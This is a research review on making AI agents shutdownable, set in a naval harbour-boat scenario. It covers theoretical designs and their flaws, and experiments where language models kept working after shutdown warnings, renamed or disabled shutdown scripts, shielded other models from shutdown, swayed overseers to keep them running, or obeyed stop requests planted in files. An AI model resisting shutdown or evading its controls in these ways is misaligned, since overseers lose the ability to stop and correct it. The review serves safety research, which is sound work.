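An uncertain AI agent can learn about people's wishes without letting anyone switch it off. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that the agent may do even better by learning what it can from observing people than by deferring to them. After that, it may have nothing more to learn from their orders. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. If the agent has another source of the same information, it may have a reason to disable its switch, consult that source and then decide. A harbour boat might do this by listening to the commander's orders to the other boats.

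This is a problem only if the agent can confidently learn the wrong lesson. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that it can. When people's answers may mislead the agent, whether it defers depends on its prior, the beliefs it starts with. Neth thinks a correct prior is probably as hard to specify as a correct goal, and the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want.

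Neth illustrates this with an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for a user called Alice. By its estimate, the hotel could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice is perfectly reliable. Because the gain is so small, the assistant should book without asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer will mislead it, whether because she mumbles, lies or misjudges her own wishes. A designer could program the assistant to ignore these possibilities, but it would then be bad at any task that requires understanding people.

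Neth also distinguishes learning from deferring. Suppose the harbour commander is wrong 45% of the time. After hearing "stop", the boat should still assign a 55% probability to firing being right. It would take the commander's view into account but fire anyway. If the boat knows more than its commander, an observer might think it listens to people until it first disagrees strongly enough to act against them.

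Some agents might refuse free information. The theorem about free information assumes that an agent maximises its average score and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may prefer to avoid information that could mislead it. Exact updating is also extremely hard to compute in large problems, so real systems will probably approximate it. An agent that allows for its own mistakes can sometimes have good reason to refuse free information. Neth doesn't calculate how often agents would refuse, but argues that a single refusal could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible.

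### A mistake in the goal itself

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers what happens if the programmers make an error. In its example, an AI system chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the person's wishes that only the person knows. There is also a 10% chance that the system contains a sign error, which makes it calculate the risky plan's value as 2 or +54.

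A faulty system always chooses the risky plan. It loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since the most anyone can gain in a game is 2, the average result is negative whatever the person orders. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the system decides for itself whether to obey it. Accurate information about the person's wishes makes the problem worse, because the system then calculates a gain of 54 from the plan that will lose 50. Similarly, a faulty boat with more information than its commander could be more dangerous, because accurate information would strengthen its preference for the wrong action.

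In another version, the programmers hard-code the system to halt whenever it receives a stop order. The person can then order the safe plan and halt any system that chooses the risky one, which gives an average result of 0.9. But if the system finds a way to avoid the point where the order can take effect, the loss of 50 occurs again.

Testing might not reveal the fault. One proposed test is to check how well the system predicts a person's choices before letting it act on its own. Carey imagines a system that mistakes two different actions for the same one and always performs the worse of them. For example, a boat's software might record "cease fire" and "slow down" as a single action and carry it out by slowing down. It would predict the commander's choices perfectly in trials, even though it would never cease fire.

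Carey concludes that the off-switch theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". Carey would prefer a module that is simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the system's beliefs and goals are badly wrong, and that the system has a reason to leave alone. This would be similar to the separate device that checks signatures and cuts the power. Carey's objection seems to me the most serious for a weapon, because people need an off switch most when something else has already gone wrong.

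### Learning from a commander under pressure

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models how an AI system might learn what a person wants. The person sends the system a set of comparisons, such as preferring a risotto with more butter to one with less. The system uses them to estimate the person's tastes, and then acts, does nothing or defers to the person. The person sometimes makes random mistakes in the comparisons, especially when two options are almost equally good. The paper mentions time pressure as one cause of these mistakes.

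The system has no reason to disable its switch if the person never makes mistakes. When the person does make mistakes, the system will keep the switch only if it is uncertain about what they want, and uncertainty may not be enough. The harbour boat is uncertain, but it should still ignore a commander who is wrong half the time.

Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 comparisons that included random mistakes. A system that kept only its best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred. Systems that also tracked how wrong that estimate might be sometimes deferred. Engineers can therefore remove deference unintentionally through the way they build the learning software. A system can also lose its uncertainty by learning a great deal, so a boat that understood its commander's aims almost perfectly would have little reason to tolerate the commander's mistakes.

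Deference also requires that sending messages carry little penalty. If there is a penalty and the system has no uncertainty, it never defers, even to a person who is always right. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value the off switch not to penalise messages to the system. A navy may be unable to follow that advice in wartime, because a radio transmission can reveal the sender's position.

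Some apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. A follow-up by the same authors, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), considers people who have to choose between options they can't compare. A commander weighing the safety of a crew against that of a fishing village might answer differently on different days. A system that assumes every choice has a best answer would treat the inconsistency as unreliability, and so have less reason to defer on the kind of decision that people may most want to keep for themselves.

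One response is to stop relying on uncertainty to produce deference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent separate goals for deferring to people, keeping its off switch accessible, telling the truth and avoiding large side effects, and ranks them all above its task. The paper proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable game. A boat built this way would defer to its commander even when the commander knew much less than it did or was wrong.

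## Indifference, incomplete preferences and shutdown as a goal

Several designs work even if an agent is certain about what people want. One ranks deference above the task. Another adjusts the agent's goal so that it gains nothing by avoiding a stop order. Others change how the agent learns from interruptions, remove its preferences about how long it runs, or make shutdown its goal. Most of this work assumes that only authorized people can reach the shutdown button. In a war, an enemy might press the button with a stolen code, jam its signal, or forge a shutdown order.

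### Utility indifference

The boat that valued staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4 had a reason to block its button. A designer could add a bonus of 6 for shutting down, but a fixed bonus works only while the other values stay the same. Holtman uses the simulated car factory to show how exact the balance has to be. People there will eventually press a button that makes petrol cars unprofitable, and the agent can give up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press. In one set of runs, the agent lobbied to delay the press if each electric car was worth 1.5 afterward, didn't lobby if it was worth 2, and lobbied to bring the press forward if it was worth 2.5.

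Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference makes the agent recalculate the bonus itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent scores its normal goal, U_N, if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it scores a shutdown goal, U_S, plus a correction term f that depends on its earlier action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

If the boat leaves its receiver alone, f is 10 − 4 = 6. Shutting down then scores 4 + 6 = 10, the same as staying on. Suppose the effort of jamming the receiver would reduce the value of the boat's guarding from 10 to 9. The correction f would then fall to 5, and the boat would score 9 whether or not anyone pressed the button, so it leaves the receiver alone. Once an officer presses the button, f no longer changes, so the boat does best by shutting down properly, which scores 10, while a careless shutdown worth only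 1 would score 7.

Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in this design. The first is that the agent has no reason to keep its button working. Suppose the boat builds a small armed drone, and leaving out the drone's stop receiver raises the value of guarding from 10 to 10.1. A later shutdown would leave the drone flying and armed, which the shutdown goal scores at −1,000. The correction rises to 1,010.1 and cancels the whole loss, so the boat scores 10.1 whether or not it is shut down. It would score only 10 with the receiver, so it leaves the receiver out. The agent will accept any amount of damage to the shutdown for even a tiny gain to its normal goal.

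The other fault is that the agent may arrange for its button to be pressed after bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent calculates a value of 10. An agent that can't reach its button might commit to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that its programmers press the button. A harbour boat built this way could try to get itself halted whenever it was losing a battle.

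Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the second fault. The first looked harder to fix, because the technique works by compensating the agent. Armstrong's own version avoids the first fault, but the agent acts as if it had false beliefs and may take bad gambles.

Holtman's refinement meets all five conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button, including that any new agents the AI builds must also obey the button. Holtman supports this with a proof and simulations. Meeting the conditions may not be enough, since Holtman later found a case where an agent met them all and was still less corrigible than people would want. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, adds that the method isn't robust if the agent or something in its surroundings can alter the agent's goal.

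The proof also covers only what Holtman calls "non-hostile universes". The agent has a reason to protect the main parts of its safety layer, but Holtman accepts that a hostile world may contain forces strong enough to break them. Making an agent fail gracefully after a successful attack remains an open problem, which a navy would need to solve before relying on the design.

Enemies pose a more immediate problem for the basic version of indifference. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't accept any loss to its normal goal, however small, to change the chance that the button is pressed. This protects the officers' access to the button, but also an enemy's. If an enemy diver swam towards the button, the boat wouldn't interrupt its patrol for a second to move away. If an enemy jammed the stop link, the boat wouldn't spend a second switching to another radio. The button would need protection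 that doesn't depend on the boat's own goals.

### Learning without avoiding interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error may come to avoid interruptions even if nobody gives it a reason to value staying on. Suppose a harbour boat is learning which route to patrol. A completed patrol is worth 10 on the northern route and 7 on the southern one. The northern route passes near a shipping lane, where operators halt the boat half the time, and a halted patrol is worth 0. A boat that averages its results will value the northern route at 5 and switch to the southern one, so it learns to avoid stop orders without any concept of what they are.

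In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed algorithms that prevent this and called them safely interruptible. One is Q-learning, a common method that values each step by the best action available next, even if the agent does something else. When operators halt the boat halfway along the northern route, Q-learning still values the rest of the route at 10, because carrying on was the best action available. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually followed, so it would value the rest of the route at 5. Orseau and Armstrong showed how to modify Sarsa to remove this bias.

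Interruptions can still slow learning. If operators always halt the boat at the shipping lane, it never learns what lies beyond. Casper explains that Orseau and Armstrong solve this by interrupting at random, with a probability that rises towards certainty during training. If operators halt the boat nine times in ten, it still completes one northern patrol in ten. But this method rules out interruptions on a fixed schedule, which Casper considers a significant constraint on training.

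Safe interruptibility doesn't cover an agent that can predict interruptions and plan around them. A planner that knows operators halt half of all northern patrols can work out that the route is worth 5 on average. It might then take the southern route or disable its receiver. Correcting what an agent learns from past interruptions doesn't give a planner a reason to accept future ones. Casper notes that the agent must also be unable to manipulate whatever triggers the interruption.

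An enemy could exploit the property that makes the learner safe. Suppose an enemy has stolen the stop code and halts the boat whenever it passes a certain rock. An ordinary learner would start to avoid the rock, but a safely interruptible one would keep going back, because it would learn nothing from interruptions, whether they came from the navy or the enemy.

### No preference about when to stop

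Utility indifference tries to make two outcomes exactly equal in value, but Thornley's theorems show that this equality is easily broken. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an agent whose lack of preference persists when the values of those outcomes change.

Someone buying ice cream might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same score as both kinds of mint, while mint with chips would need a higher score than plain mint. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete.

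Thornley proposes training an agent to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the agent's whole run from start to shutdown. A boat trained this way would prefer a good one-hour patrol to a bad one, but it would have no preference between a one-hour patrol and a two-hour patrol, however good or bad either was.

The agent chooses at random when it has no preference, but Thornley argues that this wouldn't lead it to resist shutdown about half the time. In the real world, every action leaves some chance of a short run and some chance of a long one. Obeying and resisting differ in how likely each length is, and resisting usually takes effort. The agent won't give anything up to change how long it is likely to run, just as a customer who doesn't mind which flavour a spinning wheel selects won't pay the shopkeeper a dollar to rig it. Thornley calls this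 property neutrality.

Thornley illustrates it with an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

| Choice | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the choices separately for each length of time before shutdown. Allowing shutdown gives more paperclips for both lengths, so the agent allows it. This holds even though the agent's goal is a bad one, which is why Thornley offers the design as a backup in case attempts to give agents good goals fail.

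A neutral agent can still plan ahead. Suppose it can earn its user $1 today, or $3 tomorrow if it is still running. Under a stronger condition that Thornley derives, the agent adds up its results for each length of time it might run, without weighting them by how likely each length is. Taking the dollar gives 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting gives 0 + 3 = 3, so it waits.

Neutrality doesn't stop an agent from resisting shutdown when it gives up nothing by doing so. Thornley imagines an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. In the harbour, a boat that jams enemy drones might block its own stop orders by accident. Thornley recommends having several ways to shut an agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. At least one of them shouldn't depend on radio.

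Another exception arises if an agent treats surviving after resistance as evidence of its power. If it then expected to make 10 paperclips instead of 2 when shut down late, resisting would no longer be worse for every possible shutdown time. Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist only feebly. In Thornley's example, feeble resistance raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10% to only 10.01%.

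A neutral boat wouldn't make any sacrifice to stop an enemy from pressing its button either. The navy could train it to value fighting off intruders for its own sake, but Thornley's argument requires that an agent not value resistance for its own sake. A boat trained this way might fight off a naval officer it mistook for an intruder. An enemy can also end the boat's run by sinking it. Unless the designers separately train the boat to avoid damage, it might not make even a short detour around a mine.

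### Training neutral agents

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to train for this. They tested it on simple agents like the coin collectors described earlier, which move around a small grid and can press a button to delay their shutdown.

The agent plays the same grid many times in a row, and its reward for a coin falls if it keeps choosing runs of the same length. The reward is

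λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the value of the coin and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. The current attempt is number i, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, and k is the number of lengths it can choose from. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the long run on its first two attempts. On the third, collecting everything earns 0.9 in a long run and about 1.11 in a short one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between them. Its best strategy is to choose a length at random and collect as much as possible in the time available.

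In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained more capable agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 they had never seen. On a scale from 0 (always choosing the same length) to 1 (choosing between two lengths with equal probability), the new agents scored about 0.75, while conventionally trained agents scored 0. The new agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they chose. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that random choices kept the agents from memorizing the training grids.

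A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* extends the tests to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained them on 2,048 written problems, each with a good and a bad result for both a short run and a long run. Before training, Qwen chose the long run 99.5% of the time and Llama 79%. Afterwards, both chose it close to 50% of the time, and they almost always chose the better result for the length they picked.

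A harder test used a different kind of problem, in which the model could give up some quality to make a late shutdown more likely. In one example, a model is writing a speech for a mayor:

| Choice | Score if shut down early | Score if shut down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 4 (60% likely) | 9 (40% likely) | 6.0 |
| Change the odds | 3 (30% likely) | 8 (70% likely) | 6.5 |

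A neutral agent would not change the odds. Across 500 problems that tested this, training reduced the average probability of changing them from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. In training, the models had seen only problems whose outcomes were certain, so the drop is evidence that choosing run lengths at random can lead to neutrality.

But the theory predicts a probability of zero. If the trained models drew their answers at random with these average probabilities, then over ten such problems Qwen would have a 97% chance of trying to delay its shutdown at least once, and Llama a 92% chance. A developer could get much closer to zero by always using a model's most likely answer, since changing the odds was the most likely answer on only 0.6% of problems for Qwen and on none for Llama. But the model would then no longer choose between run lengths at random, as the training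 was meant to teach it to do.

The researchers ran control tests to see whether the models had learned something simpler. Qwen mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Llama became reluctant to change the odds of shutdown even when doing so improved its score for every length, so it may partly have learned to avoid influencing shutdown at all. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to keep it running. Training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

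All of these models chose from a short written list and had no real switch to tamper with. Even so, most designs for shutdownable agents have much less evidence behind them. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* lists only three with experimental support: this one, Orseau and Armstrong's, and a 2025 method by Hudson. Hudson's method trains agents to act as if they could refuse a shutdown request without losing anything, but to accept the request when it comes.

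### Wentworth's and Thorstad's objections

John Wentworth, in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, agrees that a shutdownable agent needs incomplete preferences but worries that a capable one may act as if its preferences were complete. Suppose that out of 100 patrols, an officer would halt 50, another 25 would go badly and the last 25 would go well. The boat prefers good patrols to bad ones but has no preference between either kind and being halted. It could cause halts on the 25 bad patrols, prevent halts on 25 of the patrols the officer wanted to halt, and make those 25 go well. The boat would still be halted on 50 patrols, but the other 50 would all go well.

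This would be an improvement according to the boat's preferences, but the officer would have lost control of half the halts. Researchers call this effect trammelling.

Thornley replied that trammelling can create a preference where an agent had none, but can't reverse an existing one. A neutral agent already prefers allowing shutdown to resisting it at some loss to itself, so trammelling shouldn't change that choice. Wentworth was also fairly optimistic about overcoming the problem, but warned that changing an agent's decision rule wouldn't automatically solve it. A practical test would give an agent many linked decisions and record which halts it allows, since just counting them could miss the problem.

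Thorstad mainly objects that neutral agents lose the benefits of longer runs, and compares their reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that the authorities will either jail you or not, and you would be better off with the money in both cases, so you shouldn't pay. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely, just as a neutral agent ignores that it could make a longer run more likely.

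Thornley had anticipated a similar comparison, involving a man who asks for $10 to protect a parked car. Refusing is a mistake because the car's owner would rather pay and keep the windscreen than save $10 and lose it. A neutral agent doesn't prefer the longer run, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. But the agent's owner may well prefer the longer run. A navy would have to accept boats that made no effort to extend a useful patrol and relied on an officer to do it.

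### Shutdown as the goal

A more direct approach is to give the agent the goal of shutting down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an early model from 2016 in which the agent shuts down as soon as it can. This agent doesn't resist shutdown, but it does little work.

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson answer this in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025) by making useful work the agent's way of getting shut down. In the harbour, the navy would control the button and press it after a successful patrol. Goldstein and Robinson argue that such an agent could also serve as a tripwire. If it became capable enough to escape its restrictions, it would use that ability to turn itself off, and its makers would learn how capable it was.

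Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes an agent whose main goal is to be shut down and whose secondary goal is its task. The agent works on the task as long as it can't bring about its own shutdown.

Both designs risk producing an agent that does harm to get itself shut down, the danger that Soares and colleagues found in rewarding shutdown too highly. Goldstein and Robinson think designers can overcome this. One possible safeguard is to give the agent an easier way to get shut down, since a boat that can get itself halted by reporting a fault has no need to shell a ferry. However, the boat does less work as shutdown becomes easier to get.

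This design is most vulnerable to an enemy who can press the button. The boat's goal is to be shut down, so the enemy could offer it that instead of having to trick or overpower it. If the boat learned that an enemy crew had the stop code, it might sail out to meet them. It would also have no reason to question a forged order that would really shut it down.

This design copes better with jamming because it is the only one discussed so far that gives the boat a strong reason to restore a broken stop link. If the boat couldn't restore the link, though, it might try to get itself halted in a more destructive way.

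David Dalrymple suggested a milder version in 2022, which *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes as giving the agent a time-limited goal, so that it prefers to shut down after a certain period. An enemy would find it hard to trigger, block or imitate a clock inside the boat. But the time limit doesn't help if the navy needs to stop the boat early.

### Ranked priorities

An agent could instead rank obeying a shutdown order above its task. Rewarding obedience isn't enough if the agent just adds that reward to the value of its task. If obeying is worth 1,000 and the agent comes to believe its task is worth 1,001, it will disobey.

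Benavoli and colleagues propose two changes. First, the agent prefers shutting down if the person says "shut down" and staying on if the person says "don't shut down". Second, the agent ranks its options by obedience and considers the task only to break a tie, so an option that scores 1 for obedience and 0 for the task beats one that scores 0 for obedience and a million for the task. This prevents the agent from refusing an order because it overrates its mission. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that such preferences would be hard for an agent to learn from examples of people's choices.

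Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, discussed above, also ranks keeping the switch accessible above doing the task. This matters because a boat that only had to obey could follow every order it received and still let its receiver break.

But an agent may neglect its other goals if one has absolute priority. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might use resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. A harbour boat might test its receiver all day and never patrol, because even a tiny improvement in reliability would outrank the whole mission. Designers could let the boat stop checking once the receiver was reliable enough, but they would have to decide how reliable that is.

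Strict ranking also makes forged orders more dangerous. Under the earlier rule for stop orders, giving obedience absolute priority is like making M, the harm from a missed stop, infinite. The boat would then obey even an order that was 99% likely to be fake. The designers could avoid this by defining an order as a message with a valid digital signature, so that the boat never has to estimate whether an order is genuine. However, the boat would still obey every order from someone who had stolen the private key.

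If such a boat prioritises keeping its off switch accessible over guarding the harbour, an enemy could also draw it away from the harbour mouth by jamming its radio link there and leaving the link clear a few miles out to sea.

Nayebi also considers enemies who alter the agent, and proves that no general method can decide whether an altered agent will ever stop being corrigible. A navy that recovered a captured boat would be safer reinstalling its software than trying to prove the boat was still corrigible.

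### The designs under attack

All of these designs address whether an agent obeys its shutdown button, but none of them distinguishes a naval officer from an enemy who has the right code. Signatures, guards and separate hardware are needed for that. The designs differ mainly in whether the agent would help protect those safeguards, ignore them or interfere with them.

An asterisk in the table marks an inference made in this report. The other entries follow from published results or descriptions of the designs, few of which mention an enemy.

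| Design | An enemy presses the button | An enemy blocks it | An enemy imitates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Halts, and gives up nothing to prevent the press | Gives up nothing to restore the link | Halts if it takes the forgery for a press* |
| Holtman's refinement | Halts* | Protects its safety layer, but the proof excludes attackers who can break it | Halts unless a signature check catches the forgery* |
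| Safe interruptibility | Halts, and doesn't learn to avoid the place* | Has no reason to restore the link* | Same as a press* |
| Incomplete preferences | Halts, and gives up nothing to prevent the press | Gives up nothing to restore the link | Halts if it takes the forgery for a press* |
| Shutdown as the goal | Halts, and may seek out the enemy* | Tries to restore the link or provoke a halt another way* | Halts, with no reason to check who sent the order* |
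| Ranked priorities | Halts, whatever the mission is worth | May abandon the mission to restore the link, in Nayebi's version* | Obeys even a very doubtful order, unless only signed orders count* |

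## How current AI models respond to shutdown requests

The designs for shutdownable agents rest mostly on theory, but researchers can also tell existing AI models to stop and record what happens. If an AI-controlled harbour boat keeps going after a stop order, the AI might be resisting the order, unsure whether it outranks the mission, or suspicious that the enemy sent it. An officer on shore can't tell which from the boat's failure to stop, and the remedies differ. Clearer orders can fix confusion, and signatures can fix doubt about the sender. Both may fail if the AI understands a genuine order and carries on anyway.

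### A shutdown warning during a maths test

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies whether people could lose control of AI. *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the results. As Thorstad describes it, thirteen language models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script to shut the model down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

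Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the message added that Grok 4 should allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task, the rate fell to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

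Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. The position of the instruction may explain the difference, since Schlatter and colleagues tried it both in the user's message and in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. If so, a navy would have to test where it puts a shutdown rule as well as how it words it.

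Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, thought the models were confused about their instructions. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they built a similar test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to execute the command that would shut it down.

| What the researchers told Gemini | Compliant runs |
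|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown outranks every other instruction, and complying means running the command | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after handing in its answers | 100% |

The strict definition behind the 7% figure also counted handing in answers early or reading the script as failures, so Gemini didn't try to sabotage the shutdown in every other run. But in some of the runs where the researchers had warned it to comply, it tried to rename the script or remove the script's permission to run. Whenever it failed to comply after a warning, its written reasoning included finishing the task or saving its progress.

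The clearest instructions also removed all resistance from o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs each, but that doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that failed 0.3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without failing.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the maths test gives little evidence of a drive to survive, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for survival. Palisade mostly agrees. In *All Compute Is Food*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, attributes the behaviour to a strong drive to complete tasks. The two sides still disagree on the factual question of whether clearer wording always prevents resistance. Palisade's clarified prompts didn't eliminate it, and when DeepMind tried them in its own version of the test, they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts.

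They disagree more about how reassuring this is. A commenter on the DeepMind article objected that an agent that avoids shutdown to finish its task is doing exactly what the instrumental argument predicts, since that argument doesn't require a survival instinct. The commenter also doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance. DeepMind replied that a goal people set in a prompt is much safer than one an agent carries from job to job, because people can also put limits in the prompt.

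A navy could tell its boats that a stop order outranks the mission, and the experiments suggest this would help a great deal. But commanders also have reasons to stress the mission. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts didn't emphasise goals, and that businesses almost never use prompts that do. Military orders may well emphasise goals, so this finding is less reassuring for war than for office work.

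Prompts that stress the task don't explain every result. Potter and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes protect *other* models from shutdown, and co-author Dawn Song told Fortune that their prompts did not stress the task. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had worked well with in the past. A navy with twenty cooperating boats would have to check that no boat interferes with a stop order meant for another.

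In February 2026 Palisade Research also published a demonstration of shutdown resistance on a physical robot. It shows that a model's resistance can carry over from a computer script to a moving machine, but not how often that would happen. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

### Stop requests with a signature

The models in the maths test could not check who had sent the shutdown warning. In *ShutdownMod*, an October study, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave models a way to check. They took recordings of AI agents doing software work, cut each one off, and inserted a stop request. They then presented the recorded work to the model under test as its own. The model had to respond by stopping, postponing, refusing, or asking a controller program to check the request's digital signature against the trusted operator's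 key.

Seven models each faced 50 tasks in each of three settings, with six wordings of the shutdown request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests. One wording was a plain "stop now". The others were notices of an emergency halt by a human overseer, a production breakdown, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task or a nearly exhausted budget. Two settings came from standard benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs to fix, and Terminal-Bench 2, in which an agent types commands. The third, SWE-chat, used recordings of real developers at work.

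| Setting | Postponed, refused or kept working | Gave no clear decision | Didn't comply despite a confirmed signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.8% | 2.4% | About 2 in 1,000 tests |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 3.6% | 6.0% | About 4 in 1,000 tests |
| SWE-chat | 1.4% | 1.9% | About 8 in 1,000 tests |

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 11.7% of shutdown requests on Terminal-Bench, the highest rate for any model in one setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Qwen's 11.7% is an average across different kinds of request. It failed to comply with 27% of those that reported a production breakdown and only 2% of those that cancelled the task.

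The cases where a model verified a shutdown request but still failed to comply are the best evidence here that doubt about the sender isn't the only cause of failure. In one, Moonshot's Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Some other failures look like confusion about which command to use. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures for which Biyani and colleagues could label a reason, the model agreed to stop and didn't ask for a delay, but used the command for postponing. A boat controlled by a model that made this mistake would still keep moving.

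An AI classifier sorted the reasons that the models gave. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (39% of failures), and in another 22% the models put the task first. On SWE-bench, the models gave no reason in more than half of the failures, and in 14% they said that the work was nearly finished. Kimi took a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry, writing that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These stated reasons may not be what caused the behaviour.

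Suspicion was especially common when the request reported a breakdown, accounting for 71% of those failures on Terminal-Bench. A real stop order in a battle might look just as abrupt and alarming. But urgency alone can't explain the suspicion, because the models usually obeyed the request saying that a human overseer had called an emergency halt.

The timing of the request also mattered, but the direction of the effect varied. Qwen failed to comply with 22% of requests in the first tenth of a Terminal-Bench recording and 3% in the last tenth, mainly because it treated fewer of the later requests as suspicious. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro's non-compliance rate rose from under 2% to 6% as the work neared completion. A navy that tested its boats only at the start of a patrol could therefore miss the point at which they are least likely to comply.

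### Real requests and planted ones

Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the two benchmarks without signatures, so each request arrived as plain text. With signatures, Qwen's failure rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 47.5% to 11.7%, and Fable 5's fell from 23% to zero.

That comparison makes signatures look somewhat better than they were, because the researchers scored the two sets of runs differently. They counted any response that didn't register a stop as a failure in the runs without signatures, but put empty or garbled responses in a separate category in the runs with them. The middle columns below use the stricter standard for both.

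In another test without signatures, the researchers hid a stop request in a file or database result that the model had to read for its task. Nobody in charge had sent the request, so stopping counted as a false stop.

| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | No stop after a signed request | No stop after an unsigned request | Wrongly stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
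| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

Signatures still help six of the seven models, in some cases greatly. The exception is DeepSeek, which registered a stop much less often when it had to handle the signature procedure. A safeguard against forgery can cause missed stops just by giving the agent more ways to answer badly.

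The last two columns show the problem of false and missed stops in an experiment. Gemini obeyed nearly every genuine request but also stopped for 26 of the 32 fake ones. Qwen ignored every fake request and almost half the genuine ones. With the invented figures used earlier for the rule on obeying or refusing an order, Gemini's errors would cause a loss of about 4 units per order in peacetime and 408 in war, compared with about 47 and 24 for Qwen's. A navy that chose Gemini for its peacetime record would therefore have the worse of the two models in a war.

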